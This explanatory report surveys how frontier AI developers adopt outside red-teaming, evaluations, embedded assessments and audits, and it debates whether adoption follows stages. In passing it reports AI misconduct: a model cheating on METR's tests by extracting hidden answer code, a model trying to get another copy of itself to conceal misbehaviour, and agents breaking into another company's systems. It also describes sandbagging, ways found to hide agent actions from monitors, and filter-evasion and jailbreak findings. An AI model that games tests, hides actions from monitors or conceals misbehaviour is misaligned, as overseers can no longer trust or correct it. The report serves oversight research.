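# How frontier AI developers adopt external evaluation, audits and red-teaming over time

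## The kinds of outside scrutiny and the claim that they form stages

Outside scrutiny of frontier AI is the examination of the most capable AI models, and of the companies that build them, by people who do not work for those companies. Frontier developers are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, whose models are at or near the most capable of their time. They run many tests of their own. Some measure what a model can do, especially in areas such as hacking or biology, where the ability would help a criminal or a terrorist. Others look for behaviour that nobody asked for, such as lying to the user or getting around restrictions. Since 2022 these companies have also let outsiders test their models, in a growing number of ways. These range from a scientist spending a day trying to make an unreleased model misbehave to, in 2026, a team of evaluators with desks in the company's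 offices and logins to its internal systems.

### What a developer's own tests leave open

A developer reports its tests in a *system card*, which it publishes alongside a new model. Some developers also write a *risk report*, an argument about how much risk their models pose and why. Both are based on a *safety framework*, the company's published policy on how it assesses and limits severe risks. To see the problem with relying on these documents, suppose a company's system card states that its new model, Heron, gives no meaningful help to someone who wants to make a virus more dangerous.

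To believe this, a reader would want to know which questions the testers asked, how many attempts they allowed, who chose the pass mark, and whether they tested a version of Heron without the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests. A refusal can hide an ability that a clever user might still draw out. System cards often omit these details. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) raises the worse possibility that a company has softened or withheld its bad results, which readers can rarely detect from public documents.

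A complete public account of Heron's biology tests would be useful to the people the tests are meant to guard against. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives this as one reason for withholding some safety information, and commercial secrecy, for instance about training and computing power, as another. Most readers also could not interpret the full record. These problems motivate the idea of a go-between who sees what the public cannot, understands it and publishes a conclusion.

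The company that judges whether Heron is safe enough to release also loses sales every week it delays. Brundage and colleagues describe internal pressure on safety teams to narrow a test or sign off early to meet a launch date. The judgment can go wrong even if everyone is honest, because a close team that has worked on a model for a year can talk itself out of its doubts.

*Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the frontier developers' own industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, describes three uses for outsiders. They can confirm a company's work, by re-running Heron's biology tests or by checking that the tests measure what the company says they measure. They can study the same question with methods of their own choosing. They can also supply expertise or extra staff that the company lacks, but this is closer to hired help and gives a sceptical reader little reason to trust the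 company's results.

Developers can reply that they know their models better than outside evaluators do. A commenter under AI Lab Watch's 2024 blog post *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* recalled an employee of one lab saying that outside evaluators are very slow and that the company is far better at drawing out what its models can do. This is hearsay about one person, but the point has some merit, because an outsider who fails to find a dangerous ability may have lacked the time or skill to find it.

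Outside testers also face the same weaknesses in the tests as developers do. Their independence removes a conflict of interest, but the science of testing is still immature. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit concerned with humans losing control of AI, explains how hard it is to know whether a result holds outside the specific setting of the test. Some models may also notice that they are being tested and behave better as a result.

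### One model, six visitors

Suppose that Heron's developer lets in six outsiders, one after another.

In *external red-teaming*, outside experts try to make a model or system misbehave or fail, without following a fixed test. A virologist, for example, gets access to Heron a few weeks before launch. She asks what a malicious colleague might ask, rephrases when Heron refuses, and writes down whatever alarms her. AI Lab Watch put the usual effort at about ten hours per expert. That can be enough to find a failure nobody had thought to test for, but it does not produce a score that can be compared with last year's model. If she finds nothing, the company has still learned little about what a more patient person would find.

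*External evaluation* means testing that an outside organisation designs and runs to measure what a model can do or tends to do. The organisation gives Heron several hundred tasks it has prepared in advance, scores the answers and compares the scores with those of earlier models. AI Lab Watch estimated that such a team may have spent some 10,000 hours developing its tests. The organisation typically uses an API, a programming interface through which its computers send Heron text and receive text back, so it never sees the company's internal systems.

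NPR reports an estimate that only a few dozen organisations worldwide do this kind of work, and a handful of names recur. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit formerly called ARC Evals, assesses whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. It developed inside another nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center, according to EA Forum's *METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research)*. Apollo Research studies whether models deceive people or covertly work against their developers' intentions. SecureBio, a nonprofit, tests what models can do in biology. Transluce, a nonprofit research organisation, examines the quality of developers' own tests, among other things.

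The virologist and the testing organisation both did *pre-release testing*, which is testing a model, by any method, before the public can use it. A lot of external evaluation happens after release. Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, most outside evaluators had only the same access as ordinary users.

A government institute may give Heron much the same tests. The two most important institutes are UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute (the AI Safety Institute until 2025), and CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (the US AI Safety Institute until 2025). They differ from a nonprofit in whom they answer to and sometimes in what they know. The Frontier Model Forum sees particular value in outside testing on classified subjects, where a company may lack the necessary data. Brundage and colleagues credit the two institutes with finding safety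 problems that developers then fixed before release. In the example, the institute gives its findings to the company, which still decides whether to launch, so the test is not a licence.

*Outside review* is an outsider's published critique of a developer's own risk assessment, based partly on non-public evidence. The reviewer of Heron's risk report, for example, may never use Heron itself. She reads the company's argument, including passages left out of the public version, and asks whether the evidence supports the conclusion. An early case is METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic had argued that two of its models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, posed a very low but not negligible risk of acting on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. It gave METR the report with and without its *redactions* (removals of confidential material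 before publication), so METR could judge both the argument and what the public would not see. A review can also be revised as the report changes. When METR (2026) reviewed the chapter on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it published an original review and then an updated one that anticipated changes to the report.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) presents METR's own argument rather than a review of someone else's. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and a good deal of non-public information. METR then assessed whether AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) working inside those companies could start running without human knowledge or permission. It assessed the companies themselves, and designed the assessment to be repeated periodically, regardless of what they are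 releasing.

By now Heron writes much of its developer's software, which raises the question of whether anyone would notice if it did something harmful inside the company. Tests through an API cannot answer that, so the developer gives a small team of outsiders company laptops, building passes and permission to question staff. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) defines *embedded assessment* by this employee-like access to internal systems, staff and documents, typically from within the developer's offices. The access is essential, so the virologist would still have been red-teaming if she had merely spent her ten hours in a meeting room at headquarters.

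Charnock and colleagues describe what such access revealed in a first pilot at Anthropic in March 2026. A METR researcher found that changing a single setting could make the company's systems misclassify the activity of internal agents, which made the monitors much less likely to look at it. METR thought the flaw very hard to spot without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. At OpenAI that summer, METR and Redwood Research found a way for agents to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors, as CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports. OpenAI told them that it had patched the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes. Anthropic likens embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, though it admits that the parallel is imperfect,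 according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*.

An *audit* checks a developer's claims or practices against a stated standard and ends in a formal conclusion. Suppose the safety framework of Heron's developer promises a biology test before any employee uses a new model. The auditor asks for the logs, compares the dates, interviews the people responsible and formally concludes whether the company kept its promise. The embedded team could choose what to investigate, within the terms of its access, but the auditor has a set question to answer, so a company with a weak framework can pass even if its model is dangerous. An embedded team can also act as an auditor if it is given a standard to check against.

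People in the field use the word "audit" loosely. *Frontier AI Auditing*, whose lead author is Miles Brundage of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a group that works on how frontier developers should be audited, says that auditing in its full sense does not yet exist. Yet it counts METR's 2025 review of Anthropic among the first audits at the lowest of four levels of assurance. Under the narrower definition, the review was not an audit, because METR assessed an argument against its evidence and had no standard to hold the company to.

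### The stage claim

Heron's visitors came roughly in order from the lightest arrangement to the heaviest, which made them easier to explain. Developers and evaluators often talk as if real adoption follows the same order. In November 2026, when critics complained that OpenAI's new embedded assessors had too little access, a spokesperson replied that the company expected to "deepen these relationships over time", according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo Research, one of those assessors, called its pilot an ambitious first step toward broader access and disclosure.

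Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three tiers that Anthropic has set up for outside evaluators. Evaluators on the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those on the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may publicly challenge. Those on the top tier, which includes METR, have employee-like access and similar publication rights. SecureBio is on the lowest tier, and Anthropic says it will consider moving SecureBio up after its current review. These tiers apply to evaluators and don't show whether developers themselves move through stages.

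The stage claim is that developers move in order from light outside scrutiny to deeper, lasting commitments. It combines four premises, some of which could be true while others are false.

*Order* is the premise that lighter arrangements come before heavier ones. An arrangement is heavier if it gives evaluators more access, information, time or freedom to publish. These need not increase together, so any test of the premise needs a scale for ranking arrangements. It also needs consistent dates, because dating one company's arrangement by its promise and another's by its contract can produce almost any order. For example, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged employee-like access for evaluators on 12 September 2026, but OpenAI didn't sign agreements with four assessors until 16 November. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, judged that the terms fell far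 short of the pledge.

*Dependence* is the stronger premise that the earlier arrangement makes the later one possible. Perhaps Heron's developer let the embedded team in because it had already worked with that organisation, had a contract to copy and had seen that nothing leaked. Or perhaps a scandal frightened the company so badly that it would have let in an organisation it had never worked with. The order of events would be the same in both cases. OpenAI's announcement of its embedded assessors is consistent with both explanations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the company presented them as deepening its years of work with outside evaluators. The company also tied them to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which AI companies pledged in September 2026 to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. Both the accord and the announcement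 followed a summer in which OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems.

To tell the two readings apart, we need to know what carried over from one arrangement to the next (people, contract terms, methods) and whether any developer skipped a step without ill effect. Much policy depends on the answer. If Dependence holds, a legislator who demands an audit from a company that has never worked with outside testers may be asking for something that neither the company nor its auditors can yet do well. If it doesn't hold, there is no benefit in waiting for the lighter arrangements to mature before requiring audits.

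*Retention* means that developers neither drop nor scale back what they have adopted. A dropped arrangement is fairly easy to spot, but a scaled-back one is harder. If the testing organisation had four weeks with Heron but gets four days with Heron's successor, a list of the company's outside evaluators would not change. Showing retention therefore requires evidence about the same arrangement and its terms across several models, and a single launch or announcement is not enough.

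The remaining premise, *Spread*, is that later adopters follow the same order as the pioneers. It resembles what Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls the "race to the top". In a statement that thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reproduces, Amodei argues that a company at the frontier can raise the bar for the whole industry by showing how to build the technology responsibly. This implies that others will follow, but Spread also requires them to take the same steps in the same order. A later adopter might instead copy the newest arrangement without going through the earlier ones. The law might also determine where a developer starts. Illinois' SB 315, which Charnock and colleagues cite, requires large frontier developers to retain an outside auditor every year, even if they have never brought in outside experts such as virologists.

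## How deep an arrangement goes: access, information, time and the right to publish

Two companies can announce that outsiders tested their model before launch, even if one gave the testers a login for three days and the other gave them a month, internal documents and a version of the model without safeguards. An arrangement's depth, or how much it gives the outsider, has four dimensions: access, information, time and freedom to publish. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) treats the first three as separate choices for the developer. *Audit Cards* (2025), a template for reporting on evaluations, likewise has separate entries for the level of access and for the time, computing power and money available. Freedom to publish affects only what others learn about an evaluator's findings.

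### What each step of access reveals

*Black-box access* means that the evaluator can send the model inputs and read its outputs, but can't see the computation in between. Suppose a testing organisation asks Heron 300 times, in varying words, for a step in making a virus more dangerous, and never gets a useful answer. Heron may be unable to answer. It may also be able to answer but refuse, give a useful answer so rarely that 300 attempts missed it, or have recognised the test and underperformed, which researchers call sandbagging. In the last three cases the result is a *false negative*, because the test missed an ability that exists. Having only black-box access matters much less when the evaluator does get a useful answer, because one working answer proves that Heron can produce it.

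Deeper access helps rule out the unwelcome explanations. Developers usually start by providing a version without safeguards. A "helpful-only" version lacks the refusal training, and the developer can also switch off any classifiers, which are separate programs that block dangerous inputs and outputs. If this version of Heron fails too, refusal is probably not the reason. The test also approximates the worst case, in which a criminal has defeated the safeguards.

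The next level is access to the raw *chain of thought*, the unedited reasoning that many models write before they answer. It might show Heron working out the right step and then withholding it, or remarking that the question looks like a test. Charnock and colleagues still count this as black-box access, since the evaluator only reads text.

*Grey-box access* gives a limited view of the model's internals. A model writes in small pieces of text called tokens. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token and then picks one, usually with some randomness. A black-box evaluator sees only the chosen tokens, so it can easily miss rare answers. If Heron gives the dangerous answer once in 1,000 attempts on average, the chance that *n* independent attempts all miss it is 0.999 to the power *n*. That is 74% for 300 attempts and about 5% for 3,000. A model with millions of users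 will get far more attempts than that.

With *log-probabilities*, the logarithms of the token probabilities, the evaluator can calculate how likely Heron is to write the rare answer by adding up the values for its tokens, without waiting for the answer to turn up. This only works for wordings she can specify in advance, and a dangerous answer can take many forms. The method works well for multiple-choice questions, where she can read off how much probability Heron puts on the correct option. Charnock and colleagues note that, more generally, log-probabilities make results less noisy, so an evaluator needs fewer samples.

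*Activations* are the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. An evaluator can train a simple detector, called a probe, on activations from honest and dishonest answers, then run it while testing Heron. The probe offers some protection against sandbagging because it doesn't rely on what Heron writes.

The last step concerns the *weights*, the numbers that make up the model and that the developer sets by training. In fine-tuning, the evaluator changes the weights by training the model a little further. If a few examples make Heron competent at a task it had been failing, it probably already had the ability, though she must check that her examples did not teach it. Charnock and colleagues class fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data as grey-box access. *White-box access* also lets her choose the training objective, change activations and use gradients, which indicate how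 a small change inside the model would alter its output. With gradients she can search systematically for inputs that break the safeguards. The developer can provide white-box access through an interface while keeping the weights on its own servers.

Most of the evidence for white-box methods comes from models whose weights are public. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had piloted white-box access on a closed commercial model, so its benefit for such models is likely but unmeasured. Regulators may be the first to get this access. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that works on risks from AI, welcomed a draft EU rule that covers weights, hosting infrastructure and every level of access that a company's own employees have. The institute argued that API tests alone cannot identify some risks.

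Developers have reasons to hold back information. Log-probabilities can give away details of a model's size and design, and a leaked record of how an evaluator got past the safeguards would help attackers. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, argue that evaluators also need privacy, because it is hard to trust an evaluation fully without it. For example, a company that can read the test questions could train its next model on them. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and UK AISI have tried a system that protects both sides' secrets, but so far only on small models outside commercial use.

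### Information, time and the right to publish

Information helps the evaluator decide where to look and how to interpret what she finds. Charnock and colleagues distinguish four kinds. If she knows what went into the training data, such as whether the company filtered out virology papers, she has some idea of what Heron may have learned. If she knows how the company deploys Heron, including its standing instructions and the tools it can use, she can better explain a failure that those instructions caused. She can compare the company's own test results with hers to see whether its staff got more out of Heron than she did. She can use details of the safeguards to decide where to attack them.

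Developers can share a little or a lot of each kind of information. OpenAI once assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results, which reveals much less than the results themselves. No frontier developer appears to have given outsiders more than a basic description of its training data.

Evaluators need enough time to build a test for the particular model, fix it when it breaks and run it again. The best-known norm is in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way for developers to comply with the EU's AI Act. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code, signatories give evaluation teams enough time to do competent work, for example at least 20 business days for most risks and methods. The wording leaves room for a shorter period, although Charnock and colleagues sometimes call the 20 days a requirement. Signatories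 must also give enough time to independent outside evaluators, whom they must bring in unless the model is similar to one already judged safe or they can't find anyone qualified.

Outside evaluators have often had much less than four working weeks. They had a week or less with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example. Besides causing delay, a longer period gives the developer more time to change the model, so the evaluator may end up testing a different version from the one the public gets.

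Evaluators have also written their own standard. In 2025, the AI Evaluator Forum, whose launch event featured staff of METR, SecureBio, Transluce and AVERI, produced *AEF-1* ("Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations"). According to Charnock and colleagues, it calls for enough technical access to assess the subject of the evaluation, and for relevant information such as earlier internal results and known weaknesses. How much access is enough therefore depends on the question. Black-box access may be enough to check whether Heron answers a biology question, but it is hardly enough to rule out that Heron is sandbagging. Charnock and colleagues cite only the EU Code for the 20-day norm.

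A company has good reason to check an evaluator's report for trade secrets and dangerous details before it is published. But if the company can also block unwelcome conclusions, the reassuring reports that do appear are weaker evidence, even if all of them are honest, because readers can't know whether a worrying report would have been published. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for embedded evaluators to have full editorial control and to be open about the access they got.

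Even a contractual right to publish may not be enough to keep findings independent, because an evaluator who hopes to be invited back has a reason to soften them. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) objects that AEF-1 cannot stop the prospect of future access from influencing present findings.

### Two scales for two questions

Charnock and colleagues combine model access, information and time into three *access levels*. AL1 gives evaluators black-box access, including a helpful-only version of the model, its chain of thought and classifiers they can switch off, along with basic information about the model. AL2 adds grey-box tools such as log-probabilities and fine-tuning, and a detailed account of how the company ran its own tests. AL3 adds white-box access, full internal test reports and a breakdown of the training data. They suggest AL1 for minor updates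 and low-risk models, AL2 for significant jumps in ability, and AL3 for still larger jumps or when the decision to release depends on the result. They think companies can already provide AL2. AL1 and AL2 require at least 20 business days and AL3 more than 20, so a one-week test does not meet even AL1, whatever access the evaluator has.

They match the three levels to the Code's standards for "appropriate" measures, which the glossary of the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) lists as best practice, the state of the art, and methods more innovative than the state of the art. This is their own reading, and one could argue for a stricter one, because the Code's list of what evaluation teams should receive "as appropriate" already includes activations and gradients, which AL1 leaves out. The glossary also ties best practice to what developers accept among themselves, so the minimum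 could stay low if they all give evaluators little.

Brundage and colleagues propose four *AI Assurance Levels*, based on how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion about a company's safety and security.

| Level | Typical length | What the auditors work from | What they can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | API access to versions of one system, some documents, company statements taken largely on trust | Abilities that are hard to draw out; practice that departs from the documents; deliberate concealment |
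| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access to key systems, internal records, interviews across departments | Problems in areas they did not sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models, authority to examine anything, continuous monitoring | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
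| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks, unannounced inspections, several independent teams | Wholly new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in long-studied cryptography |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues described AAL-1 as the peak of current practice and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They considered the two highest levels not yet feasible. They estimated, with great uncertainty, that an engagement would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at AAL-1 and $1 million or more at AAL-2.

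An arrangement can score high on one scale and low on the other. Suppose an evaluator gets everything in AL3 for Heron and finds nothing wrong. The company may be running an internal variant with wider permissions, which she has never seen, or it may connect the public version to a new tool the following week. Brundage and colleagues call this an *abstraction error*, in which an auditor who is right about the part she examined is wrong about the whole. White-box access to one model doesn't prevent this error. She would need to interview staff, read records of decisions and check what the company's computers are being used for.

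The two scales differ even where they cover the same kind of access. Brundage and colleagues include logits, the raw scores from which a model's token probabilities are calculated, in the mostly black-box access of AAL-1. Charnock and colleagues class them as grey-box, although the two papers appeared in the same month and share two authors, Stephen Casper and Aidan Homewood. A list of what the evaluator received is therefore more informative than a label such as "black-box."

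### GPT-5.6 Sol, dimension by dimension

METR provided such a list when it evaluated OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. OpenAI gave METR API access to the final model, a "railfree" version and the raw chain of thought. This is the upper end of black-box access. The list does not include log-probabilities, activations, fine-tuning or weights, so on this dimension the evaluation is close to AL1 and below AL2.

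METR had enough access to discover a problem with its test. It was trying to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. But the model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. The estimated time horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, more than 270 hours if it counted as success, and 71 hours (confidence interval 13 to 11,400) if those attempts were left out. METR considered none of these figures robust. As the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) suggests, more access to the model would not obviously have helped, because the difficulty lay in the tasks and in how to score them.

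METR based its conclusion partly on information from OpenAI. The company had shared other benchmark scores, updated its answers to an earlier METR questionnaire and disclosed incidents from its internal use of the model, including attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR judged from the benchmark scores and the general trend in AI that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. The information on incidents was unusually detailed, going beyond the list of incident types that Charnock and colleagues class as minimal. METR does not mention training data.

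METR was reassured that OpenAI had caught and reported this misbehaviour. But it warned that a future model might show less misbehaviour only because it had become better at evading the monitoring, and that testing before release cannot determine whether this has happened. That would take deep access to OpenAI's internal systems, which embedded assessment is meant to provide.

METR does not state how long the testing lasted, so its length cannot be graded against the 20-day norm.

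OpenAI had more legal control over what METR published than it appears to have used. METR worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the text. Both sides informally understood that the review was only for confidential material, and METR reports that it did not change its conclusions or tone as a result. METR was also free to publish anything that rested only on information that had since become public. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, which could have included METR's main conclusion, to the extent that the benchmark scores behind it were not public. METR considered the arrangement an excellent step forward but warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

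The evaluation is closest to AAL-1 on Brundage and colleagues' scale. It covered one system, and METR got much of its information about the company from the company itself.

### When one arrangement is deeper than another

In the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, METR could do more with the model but saw less of the developer's reasoning about risk than in its 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report, so neither arrangement was deeper in every respect.

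One arrangement is clearly deeper than another only if it gives at least as much on every dimension and more on at least one. Otherwise, the comparison depends on how much weight each dimension gets, which varies with the question being investigated. A version without safeguards may be more useful than any number of interviews for finding out whether Heron could help a terrorist, but it is almost useless for finding out whether managers overruled the safety team.

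Depth has several dimensions, which complicates the premise that lighter arrangements come before heavier ones. A developer that moves from a month of black-box testing to a week of testing with log-probabilities gives evaluators more access but less time. The premise can be tested fairly only on pairs of arrangements where one is clearly deeper, or on each dimension separately.

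## Red-teaming by invited outside experts

Expert red-teaming was the first form of outside scrutiny that frontier developers adopted widely. The term comes from military exercises, in which a "red team" plays the enemy. An AI red team tests a model by acting as a criminal, a propagandist or a careless user. Companies usually give the experts they invite little time to attack the model and little freedom to publish.

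### How an exercise runs

*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes the process from the company's side. Staff first list what could go wrong, who might cause it and who would be harmed, then look for people who know those subjects. For the language model GPT-4, they gave priority to the natural sciences, cybersecurity and the model's ability to act on its own. For the image generator DALL-E 3, they worried more about misinformation and bias.

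Staff also decide which version of the model the experts will test. An early version without safeguards is best for exploring what the model can do, and a nearly finished version is best for attacking the safeguards. The full set of safeguards, including action against abusive accounts, is in place only once the product has been released to the public.

In exploratory exercises, experts test whatever they like. In more structured ones, the company specifies which subjects to test and what kind of attacker to imagine. Experts usually record each finding in a set format that may include the prompt and answer, the type of harm, a severity rating and the reason for that rating.

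Company staff then check whether the answer breaks an existing rule, consider a new rule if none applies, and change the model or its filters. Testers of DALL-E 2, an earlier image generator, got past the ban on sexual images with "visual synonyms", descriptions of innocent things that look like the banned content. OpenAI strengthened its defences before release. Findings can also become automated tests. For DALL-E 3, OpenAI had GPT-4 write many variations on the experts' prompts, then checked that the system refused or adequately rewrote them. Developers can run the same tests on later models without inviting the experts back.

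This process does not require the company to act on a report. Ahmad and colleagues themselves write that red-teaming needs thresholds set by outsiders and some way to hold companies accountable for the risks it uncovers.

### From 23 researchers to prize money

In February 2022, before it released DALL-E 2, OpenAI invited 23 outside researchers to look for flaws, according to a Vox article in the AI Incident Database. For GPT-4, it began recruiting in August 2022, the month the model finished training, and engaged more than 50 experts, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*. The experts tested early versions with minimal safeguards and later ones with safeguards still in development. In the same period, the Alignment Research Center ran a separate external evaluation of whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources.

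For *OpenAI's red team*, a Financial Times article, Murgia (2023) interviewed more than a dozen of the experts. Each had spent 10 to 40 hours testing GPT-4 over several months, and most had earned about $100 an hour. Andrew White, a chemical engineer, got GPT-4 to suggest a compound that could serve as a nerve agent. He then connected the model to scientific papers and a directory of chemical manufacturers, and it found a place to make the compound. Roya Pakzad, who works on technology and human rights, found that GPT-4 made up more names, numbers and events in Farsi than in English. Lauren Kahn, a security researcher, was surprised by how much detail GPT-4 gave when helping with a cyberattack on military systems, but she and other security testers saw its answers become considerably safer during the exercise.

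OpenAI acknowledged that its choice of testers had skewed the results. Most had ties to English-speaking Western countries and long academic or industry careers, and Murgia reports that only one was African. The *GPT-4o System Card* describes a later, broader group of more than 100 red-teamers from 29 countries, who spoke 45 languages between them and tested successive versions of GPT-4o from March to June 2024.

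OpenAI launched its Red Teaming Network, a standing pool of experts, on 19 September 2023, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI seeks diverse group of domain experts* (2023). Under the terms in OpenAI's *Red Teaming Network* (2023), members might work as little as five to ten hours a year, for pay and under a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI chooses whom to call for each project. The company described the network as a complement to outside audits.

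Two other formats gave developers less control over who takes part. In August 2023, several developers let visitors to DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas, attack their models. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) cites the announcement in which the organisers called the event the largest public exercise of its kind. The second format, the bounty, pays for a successful attack instead of for hours worked. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 to the first person to find a universal jailbreak, in this case a single prompt that gets GPT-5 to answer all ten dangerous biology and chemistry questions in a set. It offered $10,000 to the first team to do this with several prompts.

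Unlike ordinary red-teaming, a bounty of this kind defines success in advance. If nobody wins, that is some evidence that the safeguards work, but its strength depends on how many skilled people tried and for how long. OpenAI still vetted the applicants, and testing began only in September 2025, the month after GPT-5's release.

### The White House promise

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the US government. The first, set out in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), was to conduct internal and external red-teaming, drawing on independent experts, for all major public releases within scope. The companies also promised to give significant attention to five areas: biological, chemical and radiological risks; hacking; models' use of tools and physical systems; self-replication;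 and societal risks such as bias. KTVZ's *Leading AI companies commit to outside testing of AI systems* notes that this was the first time all seven had committed to letting outsiders test their systems before release.

The promise covered only models more powerful overall than anything then on the market, so a company could release a model as good as GPT-4 without inviting outside experts to test it. The promise also set no minimum number of experts or hours and did not specify what a company must do about a bad result. Eight more companies joined in September 2023, under wording that covered models more powerful than each company's own best. Apple joined in July 2024.

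Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies on the eight commitments, using 30 yes-or-no indicators and evidence the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored each company on every indicator. They agreed on about 76% of the scores, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. The average company scored 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. Average scores were lower for red-teaming (35%) and for bounties and similar schemes (34%).

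| Indicator | Companies with public evidence (of 16) | Which |
|---|---|---|
| Internal red-teaming | 7 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI |
| External red-teaming | 8 | Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Scale AI, Stability AI |
| Red-teaming of all the listed risks | 2 | Anthropic, OpenAI |
| New bounties, contests or prizes for AI flaws | 4 | Anthropic, Inflection, Microsoft, OpenAI |
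| AI systems added to an existing bug bounty | 7 | Adobe, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI |

A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so the company may still have kept its promise. Microsoft got a zero for external red-teaming because it described building the capacity but didn't make clear whether outsiders had tested its models. Inflection got one because it mentioned outside experts but gave no details. Amazon's zero is debatable, since Wang and colleagues note elsewhere that Amazon reported using external red-teaming without giving the results. Some passes are generous. Nvidia's rests entirely on its part in the DEF CON exercise, which is weak evidence that experts tested a new model before release.

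The scores also can't show that the promise changed what companies did. OpenAI had been inviting outside experts for more than a year before it signed. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report how they have met such commitments, partly so that outsiders can tell whether signing made any difference. They found that their results largely matched an earlier assessment by the journalist Melissa Heikkilä, who asked the first seven signatories a year after they signed what they had done, and received six replies. She found signs of progress on red-teaming, but less on outside reporting of flaws.

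### Why this form came first

By 2024, external red-teaming was much more common than external evaluation. AI Lab Watch found that Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reported external red-teaming, but it could identify only one recent case of a developer giving an outside evaluator access to a model before its release.

One reason is that the method is cheap for a large developer, though perhaps not for a small one. If 50 experts each worked 10 to 40 hours on GPT-4 at $100 an hour, their fees totaled $50,000 to $200,000, less than Brundage and colleagues estimate for even the lightest audit. Ahmad and colleagues still call the method resource-intensive, because staff must recruit and instruct the experts, build interfaces and sort the findings.

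The company's control over the process probably mattered more. It picks the people, the model version and usually the priorities, and the non-disclosure agreement keeps unexpected findings private until the company has dealt with them. The company also gets findings it can use. White's discovery that GPT-4 could suggest a nerve agent gave OpenAI a specific failure to fix before launch, whereas an outsider judging whether the model was safe enough could only have approved the launch or delayed it.

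The state of the science also favoured red-teaming. Ahmad and colleagues find human testers most useful where no reliable test exists yet, and in 2022 there was none for most of what GPT-4 could do. The experts' prompts were later used to build tests, which gives the premise of Dependence some support. But those tests belonged to OpenAI, and outside evaluators got no contract, method or reason to expect access from them.

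### When the outsider is an investor

Microsoft's AI red team tested GPT-5 before OpenAI released it in August 2025. Microsoft was then one of OpenAI's largest investors, and it sold access to OpenAI's models through its cloud service.

Microsoft's red team was well qualified. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) draws on the team's work on more than 100 of the company's own products. Its members were outsiders in the plain sense that they did not work for OpenAI. Microsoft also had good reason to test thoroughly, because its own customers would encounter any flaw the team missed.

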